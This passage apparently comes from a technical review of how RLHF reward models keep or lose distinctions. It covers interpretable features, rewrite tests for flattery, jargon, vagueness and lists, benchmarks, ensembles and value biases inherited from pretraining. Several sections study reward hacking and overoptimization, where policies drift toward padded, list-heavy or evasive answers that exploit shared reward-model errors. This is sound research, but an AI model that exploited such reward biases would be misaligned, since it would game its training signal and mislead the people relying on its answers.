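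Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a feature matches its label. They chose the feature most closely associated with safe answers, multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored a benchmark. Rewards for correct answers to safety questions rose, while rewards for everything else, including unsafe answers to the same questions, barely changed. Changing a feature's weight always changes the reward where the feature is active, so the finding is that this feature is active mainly on correct answers to safety questions. Being easier to interpret did not make SARM less accurate. Its 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on the benchmark, against 71.8 for an ordinary reward model with 7.5 billion parameters.

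A few well-chosen features don't show what determines most scores, though. Ferrao and colleagues looked at whole categories of features. They trained a small add-on that amplifies or suppresses features inside a frozen Gemma 2 model to fit preference labels produced by a reward model, ArmoRM. The add-on shows which features help to fit ArmoRM's preferences, but the study did not inspect a reward model directly.

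The researchers then switched off the add-on's effect on one category at a time. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the training loss was 2.58 with the add-on fully working. It rose to only 2.63 without the features related to ethics, safety and honesty, but to 5.12 without the features for style and formatting. Per feature, style and formatting mattered about 37 times as much as ethics, safety and honesty. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the ratio was nearly 6.

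This is strong evidence that style predicts those labels well, but it may exaggerate how much ordinary training depends on style. The add-on acts on one layer, and it cut the 9-billion-parameter model's score on a test of school mathematics from 75.7% to zero. The same model scored 77.8% after full preference training.

### Information the network holds and information it uses

A feature can be active without affecting the reward. In an ordinary reward model, the final layer computes

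$$r = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at the last token, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant. If $h$ contains 4,096 numbers, it can vary in 4,096 independent directions, and only movement along $w$ changes the reward. A network could therefore represent whether the dose in a medical answer is correct and still give the correct and incorrect answers the same score. For a value translation, this is the difference between a distinction that is recoverable from the network and one that its score preserves.

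Evidence that a model's activations contain some information usually comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from them. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with language models not trained as reward models. It selected the 256 sparse-autoencoder features that differed most between preferred and rejected responses, and trained a small scoring network on only those features. With 1,000 labelled examples and a frozen 9-billion-parameter model, this method was more accurate on a test of truthfulness than every reward model in the comparison. So the language model already contained much of the information needed to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones, although this doesn't establish that a standard reward model built on it would use that information.

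*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) also tries to measure which preference dimensions, such as harmlessness, a reward model uses. The method groups the model's internal representations by dimension and finds the centre of each group. It then measures how close the representation of a new pair of responses is to each centre, and treats a short distance as a sign that the model relies on that dimension. But the distance depends on every direction in the activations, including any that don't affect the reward.

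In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tests six concepts, such as agreement with the user. For each, he finds the direction in which the activations of contrasting responses differ, and measures how closely it aligns with the weights $w$ on a scale from $-1$ to 1. He compares two open reward models, one from the company Skywork and one called ArmoRM, which labelled Ferrao and colleagues' data. In the Skywork model, agreement scored 0.34 and verbosity 0.32, slightly more than helpfulness at 0.29. In ArmoRM, no concept scored above 0.08.

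Nadaf then added each direction to the activations and recorded the change in reward. In the Skywork model the change was always about 2.9 times the alignment, so this second measurement adds little to the first. The directions themselves are also doubtful, because confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet adding either one raised the reward in that model. Perhaps all six directions share a component that marks better responses.

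Nadaf's main result is that a common shortcut, judging a component's importance by the size of its term in the reward, is unreliable. These terms exist because the final activations are a sum of contributions from every component of the network, so the reward splits exactly into one term per component. In both models, the largest terms belonged mostly to components in the last few layers. To test the shortcut, Nadaf replaced a component's activations for the preferred response with those for the rejected one, ran the rest of the network and measured how far the reward moved. Ranking components by this change did not match ranking them by their terms, with an average correlation of $-0.26$ for Skywork's model and $-0.03$ for ArmoRM.

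Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, since other parts of the network can compensate when one changes. That can't explain the result for the last component, which has nothing after it to compensate. A simpler possibility is that that component adds about the same amount to both responses, so swapping has little effect. He ran the intervention on one pair of responses per category, or three pairs per model, and says the individual figures are only point estimates.

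Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, offer indirect evidence that reward models don't fully use the information in the text they read. They trained ten models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and scored how well each separated chosen from rejected responses, on a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. None of the ten reached 0.74 from text alone. When the researchers also supplied each response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how similar it was to the prompt, the best model reached 0.84. All four can be computed from text the models had already read. The experiment doesn't show whether the models failed to extract this information or failed to give it the right weight.

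To show that a reward model represents a distinction but doesn't use it, a researcher would need a probe that detects the distinction and an intervention that changes it without changing the score, repeated over many responses. This is comparatively easy in SARM, because an active feature with a weight near zero meets both conditions. Zhang and colleagues, however, concentrated on features with substantial weights.

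### Changing one attribute at a time

Researchers can test what affects a reward model's score by changing one attribute of a response and keeping the rest the same, without examining the network's internals. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used a language model to rewrite each response to exaggerate one attribute, for example by padding a short answer about exercise or replacing its specific claims with general ones.

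Rewriting also introduces the rewriter's own habits, such as a certain tone or tidier grammar, which might affect the reward. The researchers therefore had the language model rewrite the altered response again to remove the attribute, and compared the two rewrites. Both carry the rewriter's habits, so the difference in reward should come mainly from the attribute.

For each attribute, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority view was taken as the human preference. The researchers compared these preferences with the choices of four reward models trained on a large preference dataset assembled by Skywork. Averaged over the five attributes, the models' choices differed from the majority's on 39.4% of pairs. For both jargon and vagueness they differed on more than 50%, which is worse than chance.

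The models did much better on lists. They strongly preferred list formatting, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. The flattery results are harder to interpret. The models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but a later comparison found that they disagreed with people on 40.6% of individual pairs. Matching the overall rate shows little, because if models and people each chose the flattering version half the time at random, their rates would match but they would disagree on half the pairs. With only three judgments per pair, the majority is also noisy, particularly where people have little preference.

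The researchers also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the training data. Where only one response used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and where only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The slight preference for jargon may actually be a preference for knowledgeable answers, which tend to use technical terms. The training pairs don't separate the two, so they can't show which one raters preferred. Once the rewrites had separated them, people on average mildly disliked the exaggerated attributes, with a correlation of $-0.12$ between the attribute and their choices, while the correlation for the reward models was $+0.36$.

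If missing comparisons are the problem, adding them should help. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the attribute, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original winner as the preferred response. Further training on these pairs reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

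No person judged the new pairs. The researchers assumed that a losing response would still lose after the attribute was added. That is a safe assumption for vagueness but less so for lists, since people like lists and organising a weak answer may really improve it. So the extra training taught the models the researchers' view of lists, which was stricter than the raters'. If human judgments are still the target, using this method to recover a lost distinction requires people to judge the new comparisons.

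Rewrites are the most direct test of which attributes affect the reward, but they only cover attributes that someone thought to test. These five also came from single questions in English, and flattery may work differently over a long conversation. The number of pairs also matters. Nadaf's software includes quick tests of the same kind, in which Skywork's reward model penalised formatting on two pairs. That seems to conflict with what Bharadwaj and colleagues found on 100 pairs with models trained on Skywork's data. Nadaf recommends that users supply much larger sets.

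### Benchmarks for substance and style

A benchmark tests many distinctions at once by checking whether a reward model gives the highest score to a response already marked as better. The first widely used one was RewardBench. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), it has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, and some of its pairs set working code against buggy code. Such a pair tests correctness, a distinction the raters didn't judge if they missed the bug.

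*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, describes another benchmark, RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects subtle changes in content and whether superficial style affects its choices. Ordinary benchmarks can miss the influence of style. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues' extra training cut the average gap between models' and people's preference for exaggerated attributes from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but the models' average RewardBench scores hardly changed.

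Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, introduced a harder test with newly collected human prompts, on which models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it contains 1,865 cases. Outside a separate subset on ties, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would get 25%. Zhang and colleagues reproduce scores from its 2025 leaderboard for eight open reward models and four proprietary language models, among them GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranges are:

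| Subset | Eight open reward models | Four proprietary language models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 82–98% | 86–89% |
| Focus | 77–94% | 73–83% |
| Factuality | 63–81% | 57–83% |
| Mathematics | 56–68% | 53–71% |
| Precise instruction following | 35–42% | 33–47% |

Scores differed more between subsets than between most models. All twelve models were good at recognising safe answers and poor at telling whether a response had followed precise instructions. Among the open models, the largest, with 70 billion parameters, scored highest on factuality. That fits the idea that a reward model can penalise a false claim only if it can identify the claim as false, although the models also differed in their training data.

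Benchmark accuracy doesn't show why a reward model prefers an answer. The model may score a factual answer higher because it is factual or because factual answers are usually written with more care. Researchers also disagree about how well benchmark scores predict a model's usefulness in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the best models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues report that scores on their newer benchmark correlate strongly with later performance. Benchmark pairs don't test how training a policy against these rewards affects invented facts and flattery.

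### Which distinctions the scores keep

The table below classifies distinctions by their effect on the score, regardless of what the hidden layers contain. "Weakly kept" means the scores favour the right side more often than chance but are still often wrong. The evidence comes almost entirely from open models. As Nadaf points out, outsiders cannot inspect the weights of the reward models that the largest AI companies use.

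| Distinction | Status in the score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or harmful answer | Kept | Open models chose the safe answer in 82–98% of RewardBench 2 safety cases, and the features for harmful advice and offensive text that Zhang and colleagues present lower the reward |
| Positive or negative word, depending on the question | Kept | Across the ten models of Christian and colleagues, positive words scored higher for "greatest" and negative words for "worst" |
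| List or plain prose | Kept | The models of Bharadwaj and colleagues disagreed with people on about 15% of pairs |
| True or false claim | Weakly kept | 63–81% for open models on RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25% |
| Precise instructions followed or broken | Weakly kept | 35–42% on the same benchmark |
| Neutral or flattering answer | Weakly kept | Bharadwaj and colleagues found 40.6% disagreement with people, not far from chance |
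| Specific or vague answer | Ignored, often reversed | Disagreement with people above 50% in the same study |
| Plain wording or needless jargon | Ignored, often reversed | Disagreement with people above 50% in the same study |
| Naming a group or attacking it | Apparently ignored | Very low scores for the names alone in Christian and colleagues, but only in very short answers |

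## Training several reward models on the same judgments and comparing them

A trained reward model gives every response a definite score, even when the judgments it was trained on settle nothing about that response. To find such cases, a researcher can train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same judgments and look for responses they score differently. Gleave and Irving (2022) tried this on human comparisons of summaries in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, with mostly negative results.

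One aim was to make better use of raters' time. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons take more than four years of full-time work, so it would help to ask raters only about pairs that the existing data don't settle. That requires distinguishing epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the labels themselves, such as an even split among raters. More data reduce only the first kind. If a single model predicts that 50% of raters will choose a summary, either kind of uncertainty could be the reason. In an ensemble, five predictions close to 50% suggest that raters are split, while predictions scattered from 10% to 90% suggest that the data are insufficient to predict their choices.

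Gleave and Irving started each model in the ensemble as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with a new final layer of random weights. They fine-tuned the whole network on a random half of the comparisons, a different half for each model. To choose each new comparison, they drew 16 at random and used the label for the one on which the models' predictions varied most. After 4,096 labels, models trained this way were not significantly more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

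A second experiment tested whether the members of an ensemble disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth, so they knew the exact probability behind every label. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for three members and 0.36 for 42, the best result in the study. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

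Gleave and Irving suspected that the reward models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained network. Fine-tuning works with little data because it stays close to what the network has already learned, and this also keeps the reward models alike. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several language models instead, which Eisenstein and colleagues later did.

### Making the members differ

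Changing the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training pairs, is the way to vary the reward models that takes the least compute. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) varied only the seed. Resampling the data, as Gleave and Irving did, also shows how much a score depends on particular comparisons. Pretraining each model separately takes far more compute, but it lets the models differ in the features they learn before seeing any judgments.

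*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, describes several ways to build an ensemble with much less computing. Researchers can attach many small scoring layers to one frozen network, train a small set of extra weights for each member, or switch off random parts of a single network each time it scores a response. These methods limit how the ensemble's members can disagree. For example, ten scoring layers that use the same frozen activations can't disagree about anything the activations leave out.

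Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, built such an ensemble by partly training one 2-billion-parameter reward model on a mixture of public preference data, freezing its main network, and training ten scoring layers side by side. On responses from RewardBench, the ten rewards for the same response typically had a variance above 3. The gap between the preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially, so the layers differed by more than a constant offset for each prompt. They trained the layers for only half a pass through the data, so some of the variation may be left over from the random starting weights and might disappear with more training on the same pairs.

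*RewardUQ* reports that network size and initialization affected performance most. Most earlier researchers started from general pretrained models, and the comparison suggests that they would have done better with a model already tuned for reward modelling. That may improve accuracy and calibration, but every model in the ensemble then starts with what was learned from the same earlier preference data, including any spurious features.

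### Combining the scores

An ensemble can also produce a single reward by combining its members' scores. Engineers first have to align the constants that members add to all their scores for a given prompt, for example with the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues use. Only the mean is safe without this step, because it averages the constants into one that is the same for every response to the prompt. Differences between the constants can distort both the median and the minimum, and a rule that penalises disagreement would count them as disagreement about the responses.

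The rules differ in how they treat a member whose reward is far from the others'. Suppose all five members give response A a reward of 2, while four give response B a reward of 1.5 and the fifth gives it 5.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2.2 | B |
| Median | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| Minimum | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 2 | 0.8 | A |

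Under the mean, a high reward from one member is enough to make B win. The minimum prevents this but can easily be too strict. If four members gave B a reward of 5 and one gave it 1.5, the minimum would still choose A, while the other three rules would choose B. If all five gave B a reward of 5, every rule would choose it, whether or not B was good.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes. The five versions differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample drawn from the same body of web text. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each of three tasks, making 25 reward models per task and size. Two tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and one between an assistant's replies. The third used labels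 for whether a statement is factually consistent with a source text.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to the training data. The largest scored 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers then had pairs of models each choose the best of the same 16 responses, where two models choosing at random would agree about 6% of the time.

| Task and model size | Held-out accuracy | Same choice of 16, shared pretraining run | Same choice of 16, separate runs |
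|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant replies, 770 million | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 58% | 41% |
| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 55% | 44% |

Two models from separate pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time in every row of the table. Larger models still disagreed. They were more accurate, but those that shared a pretraining run agreed with each other less often than smaller models that shared one.

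These disagreements would matter little if the top responses were nearly tied, which can be checked by scoring one model's choice with the others. When the largest summary models chose the best of 64 summaries, the average reward rose from 0.67 to 2.88 as scored by the model that chose. Models from the same pretraining run scored the chosen summaries at 2.63, and models from other runs scored them at 2.35, so the gain was about three quarters as large under models from other runs. This is only partly reassuring, because all the models learned from the same judgments.

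Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, where a training procedure gives reliable results on data like its own but variable results elsewhere. Underspecification gets worse as reinforcement learning changes the policy. During reinforcement learning on summaries, they sampled five responses per prompt every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings diverged, particularly when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from separate pretraining runs. The policy was moving towards responses unlike those that raters had compared, where the training data did less to determine the scores.

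A more recent result suggests that average scores can hide differences between reward models even on benchmarks. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the overall scores of five reward models that differed only in random seed varied by about 0.011, but their scores on one category that tests subtle differences in preference varied by 0.072.

Combining reward models helped. Eisenstein and colleagues used single models and ensembles to choose the best of 64 summaries, then measured how often the chosen summary beat an ordinary one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the win rate was 85.3% for the average single model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% for an ensemble whose members came from separate pretraining runs. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion about the shared pretrained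 network.

The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. Within the separately pretrained ensemble, the four rules won between 88.3% and 90.0% of the time, and the mean won most often. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) found the same in a small test on school mathematics, where five evaluators chose among 32 answers written by a weak language model. The mean of their scores picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 test problems, the minimum for 10.8% and the best single evaluator for 7.5%. No rule was clearly better than the mean. A correct answer was available for about 37% of the problems.

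### A more favourable result

Coste and colleagues were more optimistic, using an ensemble that took less compute to train. Its five members shared a pretrained network and the same training pairs, and differed only in random seed. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, itself trained on human preferences, labelled the pairs instead of people. It also supplied the gold reward, the score treated as true quality in the experiment. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

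They then used reward models with 44 million parameters to select the best of up to 12,500 responses. The ensembles improved the gold reward over a single member by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. Taking the minimum of the members' scores, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from their mean, prevented overoptimization completely, but using the mean alone did not when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance-adjusted mean also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, while a single model needed a weight of 0.2 and performed worse as a result.

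Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the members' scores during reinforcement learning. When the policy trained against the mean score, the variance grew almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5 times with flipped labels. With flipped labels and the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. Without the penalty, the policy drifted towards responses on which the members disagreed.

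The type of ensemble doesn't explain why these results were better, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that members differing only in seed made the weaker ensemble. The labels are a more likely explanation. Coste and colleagues used the same network to produce the judgments and to measure success. If that network favoured long answers or lists, this counted as quality, so a bias the members learned from it could never show up as an error. Randomly flipped labels also don't favour any feature of a response, whereas human raters make systematic mistakes, such as trusting a confident tone.

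Eisenstein and colleagues' results also depended on the judge. Their larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the ensemble members. When they replaced it with PaLM 2, a general Google language model prompted to compare responses, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the responses worse. Both studies found that ensembles do better than single models, but they differ on how many problems remain. Eisenstein and colleagues could detect more of these problems because they used human judgments and examined the policies' responses directly.

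Banerjee and colleagues instead strengthened the penalty for leaving the starting policy wherever the reward models' scores varied widely. They trained 80 small policies with this method and 80 without it. When a larger reward model scored the policies, 29% of those trained without the method were worse than the starting policy, compared with 5% of those trained with it. The average reward was about the same for both groups (0.31 and 0.34).

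### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against five separately pretrained reward models, both individually and as an ensemble that averaged their scores, and measured how the responses changed. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies used a list. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's replies did. Training against three of the five individual models gave the same result, so the average may have reflected a preference for lists shared by most of the models.

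In summarisation, raters preferred slightly longer summaries. All the reward models learned this small but real preference, and the policy carried it much further than raters had ever been asked to judge. Its summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post.

Training for factual consistency had the opposite effect. Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, whichever member or ensemble supplied the reward. A summary that makes few specific claims has few chances to contradict its source, so the members probably predicted the consistency labels correctly. But the labels did not record whether a summary was informative, so even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would not have kept the summaries informative.

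A simplified example shows why combining scores doesn't prevent such errors. Suppose that raters slightly favour longer summaries, and that five members have learned to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points of reward for every extra hundred words. Between two training summaries that differ by ten words, the members' estimates of the gap range only from 0.08 to 0.12. For a summary with $L$ hundred extra words, the combined scores are

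$$\text{mean} = L, \qquad \text{minimum} = 0.8L, \qquad \text{mean minus standard deviation} \approx 0.86L.$$

All three scores keep rising as the summary gets longer. Disagreement also grows with length, but the shared preference grows faster. A penalty on the variance, like that of Coste and colleagues, eventually outweighs the shared preference because the variance grows with $L^2$. But with a penalty weight of 0.5, the score peaks only at 5,000 extra words.

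The result would be different if the data had not settled whether longer summaries were better or worse. Members with slopes of $-1$, $-0.5$, 0, 0.5 and 1 would have an average slope of zero, and every cautious rule would penalise summaries more as they got longer. An ensemble therefore guards well against a feature that some members reward and others penalise, but poorly against one that they all reward to different degrees.

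Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the two responses are hard to tell apart, but they underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can push a policy into regions where all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This is unsurprising for their ensembles, whose members shared a network design, pretraining text and a set of judgments. The members' shared preference for lists is harder to explain, since raters didn't favour lists overall. The members might have learned it from a pattern within particular kinds of prompt, or from pretraining.

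### What agreement leaves open

Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone can never reveal a shared error. Leaving aside constants for each prompt, suppose member $j$ gives a response the score

$$r_j = q + c + u_j,$$

where $q$ is its true quality, $c$ is an error common to all members and $u_j$ is that member's own error. If the errors are independent, have an average of zero, and the $u_j$ all have the same variance, then for $J$ members

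$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

Disagreement here is the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. Adding models reduces the error specific to individual models but not the error they all share, which doesn't affect the disagreement.

No calculation on the scores can get around this, because adding any quantity $h$ that varies between responses to $q$ and subtracting it from $c$ leaves every score unchanged. For example, $h$ could be the part of the reward that comes from length. If five members all reward length, they could be right, because people do value longer summaries, or they could all share a spurious feature. Their scores would be the same in both cases.

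Afrin and Shihab estimate that four evaluators in their experiments were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. But they measured errors against another learned model, and they show that random noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error shared by all the evaluators. The true number could therefore be higher, or it could be lower if the reference model made the same mistakes as the evaluators.

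The members' scores for a pair of responses can therefore point to some of the ways that a reward model loses a distinction, but not all of them:

| Members' scores for two responses | Likely explanation | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The gaps vary widely or have opposite signs | The data leave the distinction untested, or there was too little data or training to settle it | Which member is right, if any |
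| All the gaps are close to zero | Raters were indifferent, evenly split or unable to notice the difference | Which of these is true |
| All the gaps are large and have the same sign | Raters favour one response, or every member relies on the same spurious feature | Whether raters care about that feature |

Wide disagreement is the most useful of these signals because it gives researchers particular pairs to show to raters. If the models disagree because they have too little data, more labels of the same kind should reduce the disagreement. If they still disagree after that, the labeled pairs probably don't test the relevant distinction, and researchers need pairs that isolate it. Gleave and Irving's low correlations show that this method will miss many errors, particularly in ensembles built from one pretrained network.

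Interpreting a small gap between two responses' rewards requires other evidence. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that disagreement among raters shrinks this gap when training uses the proportion of raters who chose each response. It also finds that adding coarse labels, called anchors, helps separate a response's quality from uncertainty about preferences. The problem is worse when raters miss a difference between responses, such as a wrong dose that none of them can spot, because the ensemble shows no sign of it.

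Agreement between reward models trained on the same judgments needs a check that doesn't depend on those judgments. For school mathematics, Afrin and Shihab could compare each answer with the known solution. For open-ended prompts, they had only other learned judges. Two of these, from different model families, tended slightly to rank responses in opposite orders, with a correlation of $-0.21$, although their correlation on the mathematics problems was 0.42.

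## Checking what a reward model took from pretraining

A reward model learns from its raters' choices and from its language model's pretraining text. The ensemble members that Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained separately all used the same web text, so comparing reward models built on different companies' language models shows more about what pretraining contributes.

The models that ranked "LOVE" and "freedom" first came from the same developer and were trained on the same preferences, but one started from Gemma 2 and the other from Llama 3.2. Across all ten models in that 2025 study, sharing a base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how closely two models' token rankings agreed. But the three models ranked highest on RewardBench all came from Gemma 2, so differences in base model overlapped with differences in quality. When Christian and colleagues added leaderboard position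 to the regression, its coefficient was 0.69, while the coefficient for base model was only 0.05.

### Agency and communion

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured the same ten models more systematically, using two dimensions from psychology. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success", "freedom" and "skills". Communion covers relationships with other people, with words such as "love", "family" and "friends". The researchers took words for each dimension from a dictionary that psychologists had already validated, and scored them as one-word answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes of wording such as "of all time" instead of "ever".

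On the "best" prompts, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings are roughly normally distributed, a random ranking from the group that ranked the words higher would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time. On the "worst" prompts, both differences reversed. A model that scored agency words highly only because they were familiar would have done so whatever the question, so the reversal suggests that the models differ in what they treat as good.

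The gap is relative, though, because both groups of models averaged more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

A second dictionary, covering five moral themes, gave less clear results. On the "best" prompts, Llama-based models favoured words for authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. On the "worst" prompts, the difference between the models clearly reversed only for care. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect how highly each model scores certain words whatever the question.

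### The same gap in the language models

To find the source of the gap, the researchers examined the language models themselves. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so its probabilities can be used to rank words as answers. Among 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 ranked agency nouns higher than the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 did, and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher. The order again reversed for "worst". The pretrained versions, before any instruction tuning, showed the same pattern, which is the most direct evidence that the difference starts in pretraining.

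They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the policy that a reward produces. Solved for the reward instead, it shows that for almost any pair of language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, there is a reward that would turn the first into the second:

$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + C(x).$$

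This is an implicit reward, with the usual constant $C(x)$ for each prompt. The main condition is that $\pi_1$ gives some probability to everything $\pi_2$ might write. Llama wasn't trained from Gemma, so the formula doesn't describe a real training run, but researchers can use it to list the tokens that such a reward would raise or lower most. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, relies on the same identity.

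The raw log-ratio has a practical flaw. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 1% and Llama gives it 40%. With $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio is 3.7. A meaningless fragment whose probability rises from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-8}$ gets 9.2, although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

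$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are its probabilities under the first and second model. "Freedom" now scores 0.76 and the fragment almost nothing. To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The weighted score put all ten at the top when the prompt format matched the one used in training. One other candidate did equally well without the matching format, but its ranking changed depending on which model came first.

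In the comparison from Gemma 2 to Llama 3.2, "Freedom" scored highest among the 85,517 shared tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored second lowest, at $-0.39$, above only the asterisks that open bold type. The researchers then compared every Llama 3 model from 1 to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 model from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size.

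Gemma 2 is much more likely than Llama 3.2 to begin its answer in bold, which is marked with asterisks, and the small Gemma-based reward model was the one that gave "LOVE" a far higher reward when asterisks surrounded it. The reward model may have inherited this formatting preference from its base model along with its word preferences, but nobody has tested this.

### Training on identical preferences

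The ten public reward models differ in size, developer and training data as well as base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 models and used the same Bradley-Terry loss, settings and preference pairs for both. One set of runs used about 77,000 pairs assembled by Skywork. Another used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from the separate Unified Feedback collection. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored its whole vocabulary.

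In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved versions. It stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. The overall rankings were still changing when the gap stopped narrowing. At step 4,000 of 9,578, the Llama-based model ranked about one in eight pairs of tokens in the opposite order from its final ranking.

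Among the words that moved most, the Gemma-based model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised "marriages" and "families" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". The preference data moved both models towards a middle position, so the judgments carried some information about agency and communion, but they were weak evidence compared with what the networks had learned in pretraining.

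The number of pairs mattered much more than their source. The researchers estimate that reducing the gap between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. That estimate depends on the two base models. In further runs, a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the others remained after 106,000 pairs and seemed to widen in the Skywork runs.

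The gap was also striking in the Generalizable Reward Models, a separately trained family that includes the "LOVE" and "freedom" models and learned from more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers kept the part of the network that predicts words and added a loss term to preserve the network's ability to write. This probably protects whatever the language model already favoured, so the gap does not show that 630,000 pairs are too few under ordinary training.

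### How far the result extends

The most obvious limitation is that the study tests only one-word answers. Christian and colleagues reply that the pattern holds across 54 prompts, where the 2025 study used three. This is only partly convincing, since all 54 are versions of two questions. They also reply that earlier searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens gave qualitatively similar results. But an algorithm found those answers by searching for extreme rewards, so they are weak evidence about how reward models score ordinary paragraphs.

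Their own training runs used models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters. They point out that the public reward models have up to 27 billion, and the language models in the implicit-reward comparison up to 70 billion. The gap is therefore unlikely to be limited to small models, but these comparisons don't show how many preference pairs a large model would need to close it. The runs also trained only a small set of extra weights in each network, and full training might remove more of the inherited difference.

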